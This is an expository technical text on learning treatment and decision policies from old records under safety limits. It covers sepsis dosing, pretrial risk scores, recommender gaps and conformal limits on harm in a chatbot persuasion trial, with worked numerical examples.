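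*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial, VASSPR, that can test the timing directly. Its 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch between two strategies in a random order. Doctors are advised to add vasopressin when the other vasopressors reach 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute under one strategy and 0.4 under the other. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The learned rule's median of 0.20 lies between the two thresholds, so a benefit from starting early would support the rule's tendency toward earlier starts but not its choices for individual patients. A 2026 review, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, still describes the best timing as uncertain. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the team behind the rule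 plans to use it in clinical settings.

Researchers have also studied how doctors respond to the AI Clinician's advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used its suggested doses in 24 patient scenarios. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which tested clinicians in a physical simulation, suggests that doctors may be an unreliable safeguard. A system that improves on current practice must sometimes recommend unusual doses, and a doctor may be unable to tell a better dose from a harmful one.

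### Correct specification over many steps

None of these studies proves that its policy will keep a harm under a limit. Such a proof could use a fitted model of long-run value instead of matching whole patient histories, but the model would have to be correctly specified, which is a stronger assumption over many steps than for a single decision.

The model is of the value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted total of future rewards, or costs, after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. Realizability means that the class of functions being fitted contains it, $Q^\pi\in\mathcal F$. This is correct specification as defined for a single decision, but an analyst cannot simply fit $Q^\pi$ to the data, because a record of one step does not show the long-run total. The value function has to be built up from the one-step update

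$$(T^\pi f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[f(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the policy's action there. The true value function is the one that this update leaves unchanged.

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, propose a simple method called fitted Q evaluation. It starts from any guess $f$ in the class. For each record it adds the observed reward to $\gamma$ times the guess for the next state, fits a new function to these sums by regression, and repeats. Every round is an ordinary regression with $T^\pi f$ as its target, so the target has to be in the class every time. This condition is Bellman completeness:

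$$T^\pi f\in\mathcal F\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F.$$

Without it, fitted Q evaluation can fail even when the class contains the truth. Suppose patients are in an early or a late state, every early patient becomes a late one and stays late, and the cost is always zero, so the true long-run cost is zero in both states. The analyst uses functions with the value $\theta$ in the early state and $2\theta$ in the late one, which are correct when $\theta=0$. Half of the records come from each state. From a guess of $\theta$, the regression target is $2\gamma\theta$ in both states, and the best fit changes the parameter to $1.2\gamma\theta$. With $\gamma=0.95$ this is $1.14\theta$, so however many records there are, any initial error grows by 14% a round and is about 700 times as large after 50 rounds.

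The failure disappears if the analyst lets the two values vary separately, because that class is complete. Adding functions to a class can only help with realizability, but it may make the class incomplete, because the updates of the new functions must also be in the class. The AI Clinician's table, with one value for every combination of state and action, is complete only if patients in the same cluster face the same future. According to Le and colleagues, analysts cannot in general estimate how far a class is from being complete.

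### Coverage, and why it is not enough

The overlap condition also needs a version for long-run behaviour. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $d^{\text{data}}(s,a)$ the share of records with that combination. The coverage coefficient, or concentrability coefficient, is the worst ratio between the two:

$$\kappa=\max_{\pi}\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s,a)}.$$

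If some policy would spend 2% of its time on a combination that makes up 0.1% of the records, $\kappa$ is at least 20. When evaluating one policy, only that policy's ratio matters. $\kappa$ compares shares of time, so it can stay moderate even when hardly any whole histories match. Le and colleagues use a related coefficient and show that it is at most $LM$ under two conditions. Clinicians must take every action with probability above $1/M$ in every state, and no state can be more than $L$ times as common under other policies as in the data. With 25 actions, $M$ must be more than 25 even if clinicians choose doses evenly, and far larger if some doses are rare.

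In the example with early and late patients, coverage is good. A new patient spends 5% of discounted time in the early state and 95% in the late one, so the worst ratio is 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. Realizability also held, but fitted Q evaluation still failed, although other algorithms would have found the right answer.

Good coverage and a correctly specified class of value functions are not enough, in general, for an algorithm to learn a near-optimal policy from a practical number of records. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021), Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues constructed problems in which the class contains only two functions, one of them correct, and the coverage coefficient is below a fixed constant. Any algorithm still needs a number of records that grows as a power of the number of states. If records showed long-run values directly,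 an analyst could choose between the two functions with a modest number of records, however many states there were. The result is relevant to sepsis because patients described by dozens of continuous measurements have a practically unlimited number of states. However, it is a worst-case result and does not show that hospital data behave this way.

Linear models have a similar problem. Wang, Foster and Kakade proved in 2020 that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if every policy's value function is linear in known features and the records vary in all of those features. A one-parameter example shows how records can be uninformative. Suppose early patients have no costs and become late patients, who have an unknown cost $c$ at every step. The long-run cost is $\theta=c/(1-\gamma)$ for late patients and $\gamma\theta$ for early ones, so a model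 with the single parameter $\theta$ is correct. If all records are of early patients, they show only that the long-run cost for early patients is $\gamma$ times the long-run cost for late ones. This is true for every $\theta$, so no number of such records would reveal $c$.

Letting the early and late values vary separately would make the class complete, but $c$ would stay unknown until the data included late patients. Fitted Q evaluation works when coverage is good and the class is complete. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that a linear model of the rewards and transitions is also sufficient if the features have good coverage. The bias of their own method is small if the model can closely approximate either the value function or a second function that serves as the weights, which is a form of double robustness.

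### Proofs for the cost as well as the reward

A constrained method has to estimate two value functions, one for the reward and one for the cost. Le and colleagues treat the task as a repeated game with a penalty $\lambda$ on the cost. Each round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm learns the policy with the best combination of reward and penalised cost.
2. It estimates that policy's reward and cost by fitted Q evaluation.
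3. It raises the penalty if the cost is over the limit and lowers it if there is room.
4. It stops when neither a different policy nor a different penalty would change the result by much.

The algorithm returns a mixture of the policies from all its rounds, and the safety guarantee applies to the mixture's average side-effect rate. If half the mixture has a rate of 5% and the other half a rate of 17%, the average meets a limit of 11%. But a hospital that draws one policy at random and uses it for every patient has a 50% chance of getting one with a 17% rate.

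The theorem gives a finite-sample guarantee for both quantities, assuming good coverage and completeness. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the cost exceeds the limit by no more than a margin for sampling error and some smaller terms that depend on the algorithm's settings. The sampling margin has the form

$$\frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\,\sqrt{\beta}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\beta$ is their coverage coefficient and $\epsilon$ halves when the number of records quadruples. At the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99, the first fraction is about 1,000. The corresponding factor for the reward is at least four million. The theorem therefore shows what the errors depend on, but with realistic amounts of data it would not certify a dosing policy. It also allows a small overspend, so a designer who needs the true limit kept would have to aim below it.

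Le and colleagues experimented with a grid game with holes to avoid and a simulated racing car with limits on braking and on straying from the middle of the lane. Their final policies kept to the limits in both, even though the behaviour in the data had not.

Later algorithms try to work with partial coverage, which means that the records cover one good policy instead of all possible ones. Most do this through pessimism, scoring each policy by an estimate that is more cautious where records are scarce. A policy that relies on untried actions then ranks below one that the data support. In a constrained problem, the cautious estimate is low for the reward and high for the cost. In the example of groups A and B, with no treated records in B, a pessimistic algorithm would have to allow for everyone treated in B getting the side effect, so the limit of 0.11 would permit treating at most 12% of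 B. Since the benefit in B is also unknown, the cautious choice is to treat only A, for a gain of 0.15.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the game between policy and penalty but let the user plug in any existing algorithm for learning from old records. Their theorem assumes that this algorithm comes within some average error of the best policy. The final error is then at most that average error plus a term that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. The algorithm's error depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy, so the theorem also needs whatever coverage and specification assumptions the algorithm requires.

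The theorem says that the policy and penalty are close to balance, which is not yet a limit on cost. If $B$ is the highest penalty that the algorithm may use and $\epsilon$ is the total error, a short calculation gives

$$\text{overspend}\le\frac{\text{extra reward over the best affordable policy}+2\epsilon}{B}.$$

This is the same kind of bound as the one for Sun's trade-off rule, and it has the same weakness if $B$ is too low. In the example of groups A and B, the shadow price of the limit is about 0.67. An algorithm whose penalty rate could not exceed 0.5 would treat everyone, because group B's gain of 0.20 is more than the penalty of 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. The side-effect rate would then be 0.20. Raising $B$ prevents this but magnifies any error in the estimated cost.

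Chemingui and colleagues consider repeated evaluation of policies from old records unstable, so the practical version of the method skips it and chooses among a few fixed penalties instead. With only two penalties, it matched or outperformed earlier methods on a set of simulated control tasks, including some with tight cost limits. The researchers could check that the finished policies met those limits by running them in the simulator, but the same check for a sepsis policy would be a trial on patients.

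## Pretrial release, where overlap is absent

Doctors treat similar sepsis patients differently, so hospital records contain at least a few examples of most doses. A fixed scoring rule does not produce this variety. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial sees the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on the person's age, current charge and criminal history. Two people with the same recorded facts always get the same scores, so the records never show what would have happened if either had been scored differently. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) asked whether anyone can safely improve such a rule using only the data it produces.

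### A propensity of zero or one

The assessment gives one score for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a flag for the risk of a new violent crime. Four or more of seven possible points trigger the flag. A current violent charge adds two points, plus one more if the person is 20 or younger. A pending charge adds one, having any earlier conviction adds one, and earlier violent convictions add one or two. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where the data come from, the two scores and the flag determine whether the judge sees a recommendation for cash bail or for a signature bond, which requires no payment up front. The judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

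Suppose a county considers raising the threshold from four points to five. Everyone with exactly four points would lose the flag, but the records contain nobody with four points and no flag. The propensity of not flagging them is therefore zero, and importance weighting has no records to reweight. Unconfoundedness does hold, because only the recorded facts determine the flag. The main worry here is the lack of overlap, whereas with sepsis it was what doctors knew but did not write down.

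Dane County also ran a trial that randomised whether the judge saw the assessment at all. The trial can show what happens when judges see the flag for four-point cases and when they see no assessment, but not what they would do with an assessment that leaves those people unflagged.

### From bounds to a policy

Let $m(a,x)$ be the average outcome for people with profile $x$ when the recommendation is $a$, and let $\pi_0$ be the current rule. The method of Ben-Michael and colleagues has four steps:

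1. Keep what the data identify. Wherever a new policy agrees with $\pi_0$, the records show its outcomes directly.
2. State a restriction on how outcomes vary between profiles. One option is that similar profiles have similar outcomes, $|m(a,x)-m(a,x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$, where $d$ is the distance between two profiles and $L$ is the largest change allowed per unit of distance.
3. Find the highest and lowest values of each missing outcome that fit both the records and the restriction. Statisticians call this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer to a range.
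4. Choose the policy with the best worst case relative to the current rule,

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{m\in\mathcal M}\;\big[V(\pi;m)-V(\pi_0)\big],$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the set of outcome functions that survive step 3.

For example, suppose that 8% of people with three points, who are not flagged, are arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial. The rate is 9% for people with four points and 10% for those with five, all of whom are flagged. The analyst assumes that one extra point changes the rate by at most 3 percentage points if the flag stays the same. Without the flag, the rate at four points would then be at most 11%. Removing the flag from 100 people with four points would lead to at most two more violent arrests, and it would spare all 100 a flag that makes cash bail more likely. If the county considers a violent arrest less than 50 times as bad as a flag, the change is an improvement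 even in the worst case. At five points, the rate without the flag could be as high as 14%, or four more arrests per 100 people, so the break-even ratio falls to 25. A county that considers a violent arrest 40 times as bad as a flag would raise the threshold from four points to five, but no higher.

The safety guarantee relies on the current rule being one of the candidates. The current rule's difference from itself is zero, so the chosen policy's worst-case difference from it is at least zero. If the true outcomes satisfy the restriction, the chosen policy does at least as well as this worst case, so it is no worse than current practice. With a finite sample, the observed rates are also uncertain, so the method widens the bounds to make them all hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. The chance of adopting a worse policy is then at most $\delta$, apart from a sampling term that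 shrinks as the data grow.

Without any restriction, the unflagged rate at four points could be anything up to 100%. Every change would then have a very bad worst case, so the method would return the current rule.

### What the data justified changing

In the Dane County data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that some components of the assessment could safely classify people as lower risk. This held for a wide range of views about how bad the different outcomes are. The analysis was uninformative about several other components, so the method leaves them unchanged. This does not endorse their scores, because data from a deterministic rule cannot show whether those scores are good or bad without stronger assumptions.

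The example suggests why the changes went towards lower risk. Removing a flag saves a known cost, so only the possible harm needs a bound, whereas adding a flag has a known cost and an uncertain benefit. If the county flagged people with three points, their arrest rate could rise from 8% to as much as 12% under the same restriction, so in the worst case the county would have both the cost of the flags and more arrests. A method that evaluates changes by their worst case will therefore tend to remove interventions whose cost is known.

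The guarantee covers the average over everyone arrested, for one weighting of the outcomes. A policy that is safe when a violent arrest counts 40 times as much as a flag may be unsafe if it counts 60 times as much. A safe policy can also leave a subgroup, such as young men or people from one neighbourhood, worse off as long as others gain enough. A county could demand safety for each subgroup, but each has fewer records, so the bounds would be wider. Limiting how many individuals end up worse off is a separate problem.

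### A restriction in place of overlap

In the example, the guarantee depends entirely on the figure of 3 percentage points. An analyst can check how much the rate changes at each step from zero points to three, and would have to reject the figure if any of those changes were larger than 3 percentage points. But the step that matters is from three points to four without a flag, and no record shows it. There is also some reason to expect a jump there, because everyone with four points has either a current violent charge or at least three earlier violent convictions, whereas some people with three points have neither.

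If the true unflagged rate at four points were 20%, removing the flags would lead to 11 more violent arrests per 100 people, although the method guaranteed at most two. More records would make the 8% and 9% estimates more precise but would not change the allowance of 3 points.

The trial allows a somewhat more believable restriction. Because it shows what happens to every kind of person when the judge sees no assessment, Ben-Michael and colleagues can restrict how the effect of showing the assessment varies between profiles, without restricting the outcomes themselves. Violent crime may rise steeply with the number of points even if a flag changes the judge's behaviour by about the same amount at four points as at five. This is plausible, but still an assumption about people the data do not cover.

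Correct specification requires less here than in an ordinary regression, because the restriction allows any curve whose steps are small enough. A straight line through the rates at zero to three points gives a single prediction for four points, which is right only if the true relationship is linear. However, a deterministic rule leaves no records for a doubly robust correction, so the proof depends entirely on correct specification.

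### What must be true of B

In the example of groups A and B, the clinic's records cover treatment only in A, where the average gain is 0.30 and the side-effect rate is 10%. Before anyone in B gets the treatment, the analyst has to assume that the average gain in B is less than 0.30 below the gain in A, because otherwise treating B might do no good. The analyst also has to assume an upper limit on the side-effect rate in B, and that limit determines how many people in B the policy may treat.

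Treating all of A uses 0.05 of the limit of 0.11. If the side-effect rate in B is at most $0.10+L$, the policy can treat up to a share $0.12/(0.10+L)$ of B. The table shows this share for several values of $L$, along with the overall side-effect rate if the true rate in B is 50%.

| Assumed largest difference between A and B | Worst rate in B | Share of B treated | Actual overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
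| 0.02 | 12% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 20% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 30% | 40% | 0.15 |
| 0.40 | 50% | 24% | 0.11 |
| No restriction | 100% | 12% | 0.08 |

The true difference is 0.40, so the policy keeps to the limit in the last two rows and breaks it in the first three. The clinic's records are equally consistent with all five rows. A designer under pressure to show results has an incentive to choose a small $L$, because a smaller $L$ is a more optimistic assumption and gives a larger estimated benefit.

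### Films that nobody was shown

Recommender systems have the same gap on a much larger scale. A streaming service with a huge catalogue may never have shown most of its films to a given kind of user. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) call such records support-deficient and show that importance weighting can fail badly on them even with unlimited data.

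As in the insulin test, plain importance weighting in effect gives every unsupported action a reward of zero, which is cautious only if zero is the worst possible reward. In an example by Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards range from −1 to 0, and the true value is −0.1 for a good policy and −0.7 for a bad one. If the bad policy puts at least 60% of its probability on unsupported actions, the algorithm may choose it no matter how many records there are.

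They compare three responses, and each gives a different answer for groups A and B:

- **Restrict the actions.** The new policy may take only actions that the logging policy sometimes took. Nobody in B gets the treatment, and the gain is 0.15.
- **Extrapolate the rewards.** The analyst fills in a value for each unsupported action, either from a regression or by assuming the worst. A regression led to the plan to treat 40% of B, which broke the limit.
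- **Restrict the policies.** The new policy may put at most a set share of its probability on unsupported actions. For the plan to treat 40% of B, that share is 0.2 of the whole population. A cap of 0.06 would keep side effects within the limit even if everyone treated in B had them.

Checking the cap doesn't require knowing which actions are unsupported. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average importance weight and the share of probability on unsupported actions add up to 1, which is why an average weight of 0.8 revealed the gap in B earlier. But the check can take a lot of data. Under their finite-sample bound, if the rarest supported action has a probability of 1%, estimating the share to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 7.4 million records.

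To test the three responses, Sachdeva and colleagues turned labelled photographs and credit-card records into logged decisions and removed every action whose probability was below 1%. Restricting the actions did poorly, probably because the best action was often among those removed. Restricting the policies and the doubly robust estimate both did well. The researchers then deliberately misspecified the regression by withholding some of its inputs. This made the doubly robust estimate much worse but did not affect the restriction on policies, which uses no regression. They recommend restricting the policies in practice, especially where analysts doubt their models.

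How useful that recommendation is for a safety guarantee depends on how much harm an unsupported action can do. In the experiments, a mistake meant a mislabelled photograph, and the researchers chose the strength of the restriction by estimated performance on validation data. A hospital or court would have to base the cap on the worst possible harm, which usually makes it very small. With the Public Safety Assessment, each profile has only one supported action, so restricting the actions permits no change. Ben-Michael and colleagues use bounds, a form of extrapolation that allows a range of values where a regression would give a single value.

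### Extrapolating the judge's response

A recommendation affects a defendant only if the judge acts on it. Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, uses this fact to reduce the assumptions an analyst needs. She studies encouragement policies, in which the decision-maker controls a recommendation or reminder and someone else decides whether to treat.

Let $q_r(x)$ be the probability that a judge orders supervision for profile $x$ after recommendation $r$, and let $m_1(x)$ and $m_0(x)$ be the average outcomes with and without supervision. If the recommendation affects the outcome only through supervision, the average outcome under $r$ is

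$$m_0(x)+q_r(x)\,\big(m_1(x)-m_0(x)\big).$$

With a deterministic rule, the analyst can estimate $q_r$ for only one value of $r$ in each profile. But judges don't always follow the recommendation, so the same profile includes both supervised and unsupervised people, and the analyst can estimate $m_1$ and $m_0$ from the data. The analyst then has to extrapolate only how judges would respond to a recommendation the rule never makes for that profile.

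Suppose the rule always recommends supervision for some profile, and judges order it in 60% of cases. Among these defendants, 20% of those supervised and 30% of the others miss a court date, or 24% overall. Assume that a recommendation never makes supervision less likely. If the rule stopped recommending supervision, judges would then order it for between 0% and 60% of these defendants, and between 24% and 30% would miss a date. That range is narrow for such a mild assumption. The range may be narrower still if judges' responses also vary only slowly between profiles.

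The method depends on assumptions about the judges. Unconfoundedness is no longer guaranteed, because it now has to hold for the decision to supervise, and judges may see things in court that nobody records. The method also assumes that judges respond to recommendations under the new rule as they did under the old one. Judges who notice that the rule has become more lenient might start to trust it less, or more. Zhou therefore considers the method most suitable for small changes to existing rules.

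An agency that can randomise its encouragements doesn't need to extrapolate. Zhou uses a randomised trial in San Francisco, in which text messages reminded people receiving food assistance about the interview required to keep it. Those who gained most from the interview also tended to respond most to the reminder, but the rank correlation was 0.68 for white recipients and only 0.45 for others. A policy that targets the largest overall effect therefore favours people who respond readily to reminders, some of whom need the help less.

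### Supervised release in Cook County

Her other case study uses records from Cook County, Illinois, where a matrix based on two of the assessment's scores recommends who should be released under electronic monitoring. The matrix recommends the strictest supervision for about 18% of people. Zhou looked for a better matrix, also with one recommendation for each pair of scores. The new matrix had to stay within the same 18%, and if it recommended supervision for one pair of scores, it had to do so for higher pairs too. She assumed that a recommendation never makes supervision less likely, and that judges' responses change between profiles no faster than the largest rate of change in the part of the data with good overlap. As with the violent-crime flag, that limit cannot be checked in the part of the data without overlap.

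The scorecard minimises a weighted sum in which a missed court date counts for 100 and supervision for 20. Supervising someone is then worthwhile only if it lowers their chance of missing a court date by more than 20 percentage points. A court that gave supervision a lower weight would get a different scorecard.

Under the existing matrix, the gap in supervision rates between groups could be as large as 5.7 percentage points within the allowed range of judges' responses. Under the new scorecard, it was at most 2.5 points, even though the scorecard was chosen only for its low cost. Letting the recommendations also depend on age reduced the gap to 2.2 or 2.3 points. When Zhou allowed for unrecorded influences of limited strength on the decision to supervise, a similar scorecard kept the gap to about 2.6 points, but it was harder to tell from the data who benefits from supervision.

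These figures bound a disparity between groups, not the number of missed court dates or new crimes. They also come only from people whom judges released. If a new scorecard led judges to release people they now detain, or to detain people they now release, neither the estimated outcomes nor the bound on the disparity would account for that change.

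## A chatbot treatment with a limit on people made worse off

A county can adopt a release policy that does no worse on average and still leave some defendants worse off. Treatments meant to change people's minds have the same problem. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and had some of them talk with a version of ChatGPT that tried to argue them out of it. These conversations reduced belief by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But an argument that persuades most people may make others more stubborn, and anyone who offers such conversations to millions of people might want to limit how often that happens.

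Jin and Egami use this trial to demonstrate conformal policy learning, a method for deciding who should get a treatment while limiting the harm rate. The harm rate is the share of all people who both get the treatment and end up worse off because of it.

### A share of people that no trial can measure

In the example of groups A and B, the limit was on side effects, which a clinic can count among the people it treats. The harm rate instead concerns the outcome that the treatment is meant to improve. If 1 stands for success and 0 for failure, the treatment harms a person when $Y(1)=0$ and $Y(0)=1$. Nobody can count these cases because nobody sees both outcomes for the same person.

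Suppose a trial finds that 70% of people succeed with the treatment and 40% without it. All three of these populations would produce that result:

| | Harmed | Helped | Succeed either way | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible harm | 0% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 12% | 42% | 28% | 18% |
| Most possible harm | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0% |

A larger trial would estimate the 70% and the 40% more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which row is true. The usual remedies wouldn't help either, because the trial already has perfect overlap and no hidden influences on who got the treatment.

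The data do set an upper limit. A harmed person must fail with the treatment and succeed without it, so the harmed share cannot be larger than the share who fail with it or the share who succeed without it. Write $m_1(x)$ and $m_0(x)$ for the success rates with and without treatment among people with recorded facts $x$. The largest possible share of harmed people is then

$$h(x)=\min\{1-m_1(x),\;m_0(x)\},$$

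or 30% in the example. Nathan Kallus showed in 2022 that this bound is sharp, meaning that some population consistent with the data reaches it.

Recorded facts about people can lower the bound. Suppose half of the people in the example always succeed with the treatment and succeed 60% of the time without it, while the other half succeed 40% of the time with it and 20% without. The overall rates are still 70% and 40%. But the treatment cannot harm anyone in the first half, and it can harm at most 20% of the second, so the overall bound falls from 30% to 10%.

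### Benefit per unit of possible harm

Since the true harm rate is unknown, Jin and Egami limit the worst case. With $\tau(x)=m_1(x)-m_0(x)$ for the average gain, the best policy solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\big[\pi(X)\,\tau(X)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\big[\pi(X)\,h(X)\big]\le\alpha,$$

where $\pi(X)$ is the probability of treatment and $\alpha$ is the limit. This is the budget problem of the employment agency again, with possible harm as the cost. The solution ranks people by $\tau(x)/h(x)$, the gain per unit of possible harm, and treats them in that order until the limit is reached or the gain is no longer positive.

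This ranking can differ a lot from a ranking by gain. Suppose the treatment raises the success rate from 0.4 to 0.7 in group A and from 0.1 to 0.3 in group B. The gains are 0.30 and 0.20, as before. The possible harm is 0.30 in A but only 0.10 in B, because few people in B succeed without the treatment and so few can be made worse off by it. B therefore ranks first. With a limit of 0.11 on the harm rate, treating all of B uses 0.05, and the remaining 0.06 is enough to treat 40% of A. The total gain is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.16. A policy that started with A would reach the limit after treating 73% of that group, for a gain of 0.11.

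Jin and Egami also describe a version that treats as many people as possible, ranking them by $h(x)$ alone. They compared it with the welfare version in a simulation with a limit of 1%. In half of the population, the treatment raised success from 35% to 65%. A quarter nearly always succeeded and gained very little, and the last quarter nearly always failed and did slightly worse with the treatment. The version that maximises the number treated spread its treatments over the last two groups, including the one that the treatment made worse on average. A limit on harm therefore does not by itself ensure that a treatment does any good. The welfare version, which treats only people with a positive predicted gain, put most of its treatments in the group with large gains, though it treated fewer people overall.

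### From trial records to a decision

Conformal methods judge a new case by its rank among past cases. Here each decision becomes a test of the hypothesis that the treatment would harm this particular person, and the person gets the treatment only if the test rejects that hypothesis. For a trial that assigned treatment with probability one half, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the records into a training part and a calibration part. On the training part it fits models of $m_1$ and $m_0$, which give everyone a predicted gain, a predicted possible harm and a ratio of the two.
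2. In the calibration part, it flags every record that could be a case of harm. These are the treated people who failed and the untreated people who succeeded.
3. It keeps only some of the calibration records. Where the models predict that $1-m_1(x)\le m_0(x)$, it keeps the treated people, and elsewhere the untreated ones.
4. For a new person it computes a p-value,

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of kept, flagged records with a ratio at least as high}}{1+\text{number of kept records}}.$$

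5. It treats the person if $p\le\alpha$ and the predicted gain is positive.

The flag is what Jin and Egami call a proxy label. Anyone the treatment would harm gets a flag in either arm of the trial, because they fail if treated and succeed if not. Some people the treatment would not harm also get a flag, such as a treated person who would have failed anyway.

Step 3, selective calibration, reduces these false alarms. If 70% succeed with the treatment and 40% without it, the flag marks 30% of the treated people and 40% of the untreated ones. Keeping only the treated people lowers the flagged share to 30%, which equals the worst-case bound. Using both arms, or the wrong one, would still keep harm under the limit but would leave more people untreated than necessary.

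With 999 kept records and a limit of 2.5%, a new person gets the treatment if at most 24 flagged records have an equal or higher ratio. This is equivalent to ranking past participants from the highest ratio to the lowest and treating a new person only if they rank above the 25th flagged participant. With fewer than 39 kept records, the p-value is always above 2.5%, so nobody gets the treatment.

### Why the limit holds when the models are wrong

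The proof adds the new person to the 999 people in the kept records and uses a hypothetical list of everyone among the 1,000 whom the treatment would harm, ordered from highest ratio to lowest. If the new person is on that list and gets the treatment, at most 24 flagged people rank as high. Everyone on the list from the kept records has a flag, so at most 24 of them rank as high, and the new person must be among the first 25 on the list. All 1,000 people are random draws from the same population, so the new person is equally likely to be any of them, and the chance of being one of those 25 is at most 25/1,000, or 2.5%.

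The harm rate stays within the limit even if the models are inaccurate. A bad model ranks people poorly, so the 25th flag comes early and the policy does less good. The proof assumes that the new person comes from the same population as the trial, that the models were trained on separate records, and that the propensities are known. In a balanced trial, everyone has a one-half probability of landing in the arm that step 3 keeps for people like them, so the kept records are a fair sample.

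If the trial assigned treatment with other probabilities, the algorithm weights each record by one over its probability of being kept. The new person's weight goes into the numerator of the p-value, which gives some protection where overlap is weak. Suppose the calibration part has 2,000 people, so the weights of the kept records add up to about 2,000. A new person whose type had a 1% chance of being kept has a weight of 100, so their p-value is at least 100/2,100, or 4.8%. With a limit of 2.5%, that person will not get the treatment, however good the prediction is.

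Correct specification matters for welfare instead. If the fitted success rates approach the true ones as the data grow, the policy's welfare approaches that of the best policy whose worst-case harm is under the limit. Otherwise, the policy may treat the wrong people or too few people.

Jin and Egami checked both claims in simulations with 500 to 2,000 records and a limit of 10%, using populations with as much harm as the success rates allow. Their method kept harm at the limit in all four populations, even when the models lacked some of the relevant facts. Poor models reduced welfare moderately. Three other methods greatly exceeded the limit. One of them added up the predicted possible harm, starting with the people at least risk, and stopped at 10%. Like the Lyft program and Sun's plug-in rule, it uses its estimates as if they were exact, so errors in the fitted success rates directly affected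 the harm rate.

### Records from outside a trial

With ordinary records, analysts have to estimate the propensities, and the guarantee becomes asymptotic. It also requires unconfoundedness, overlap and some technical conditions. But it is doubly robust, meaning the harm rate approaches a value no higher than the limit if either the weights or the outcome models are right.

Ordinary estimated weights would not give this protection. Jin and Egami first estimate the weights and then adjust them so that the kept records match the whole calibration sample on both the average predicted harm among the people whom the policy would treat and the average estimated weight. If the outcome models are right, matching the predicted harm means the weighted records give the correct total at the cutoff, even if the weights are wrong for individual people. If the estimated weights were already right, the adjustment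 hardly changes them.

When both models are approximately right, their errors partly cancel. Even if each error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of records, the excess harm still shrinks with the square root. At those rates, going from 1,000 to 16,000 records would halve the models' errors and cut the excess harm to a quarter.

Jin and Egami built a population with hidden subgroups to see what happens when both models are wrong. In one subgroup, nearly half of the people succeeded without the treatment, so it could harm many of them, and hardly any more succeeded with it. People in this subgroup were also the most likely to have had the treatment. The correct models included the subgroups, while the misspecified ones used only the raw facts that defined the subgroups.

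With a limit of 5%, the average harm rate over 200 runs stayed within the limit when at least one of the two models was correct. When both were wrong, it could exceed the limit by what Jin and Egami call a moderate amount. They designed the population to make the method fail, and note that in many other settings the false alarms among the flags leave enough room to absorb the errors. Random forests, flexible models that can find subgroups automatically, kept the harm rate within the limit using only the raw facts. This is reassuring about one kind of misspecification, but it is little evidence about cases where doctors or moderators acted on a fact that nobody recorded, because the simulated records contained everything that mattered.

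### The conversations about conspiracy theories

Before and after a conversation, participants in the trial rated how strongly they believed their chosen theory. The control group also talked with a GPT model, but about a neutral topic. Jin and Egami counted a final score below 50 as a success. They used 40% of the participants for training, 40% for calibration and 20% (667 people) for testing.

Among the test participants, 27.4% of those in the persuasion group and 10.0% of those in the control group ended below 50. From these figures alone, the possible harm from treating everyone would be 10.0%, since treatment can only make someone worse off if they would have ended below 50 after a neutral chat. The models also used demographic and political facts, trust in AI, the initial belief score and a numerical summary of the stated theory, which lowered the estimated possible harm to 3.9%, still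 above the limit of 2.5%.

| Policy | People treated, of 667 | Estimated possible harm (standard error) | Estimated success rate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% (1.1) | 27.4% (2.2) |
| Conformal, most welfare | 605 | 2.5% (0.9) | 25.4% (2.5) |
| Conformal, most people treated | 615 | 2.1% (0.9) | 25.0% (2.3) |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.1% (0.02) | 10.4% (1.8) |
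| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% (1.9) |

The welfare version withheld the persuasive conversation from 62 people and kept about 89% of the gain in the success rate. Per 667 people, it reduced the possible cases of harm from about 26 to 16 but led to about 13 fewer successes. That loss already accounts for any harm avoided, so the conversation would probably have benefited the 62 people on average, though the standard errors leave this very uncertain. A designer who adopts such a limit has to care more about making someone worse off than about failing to make someone better off.

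The policy mostly treated people with firm beliefs. They were less likely than others to end below 50 after either conversation, but the persuasive one had a large effect on them. Familiarity with AI and trust in it hardly affected who got the treatment.

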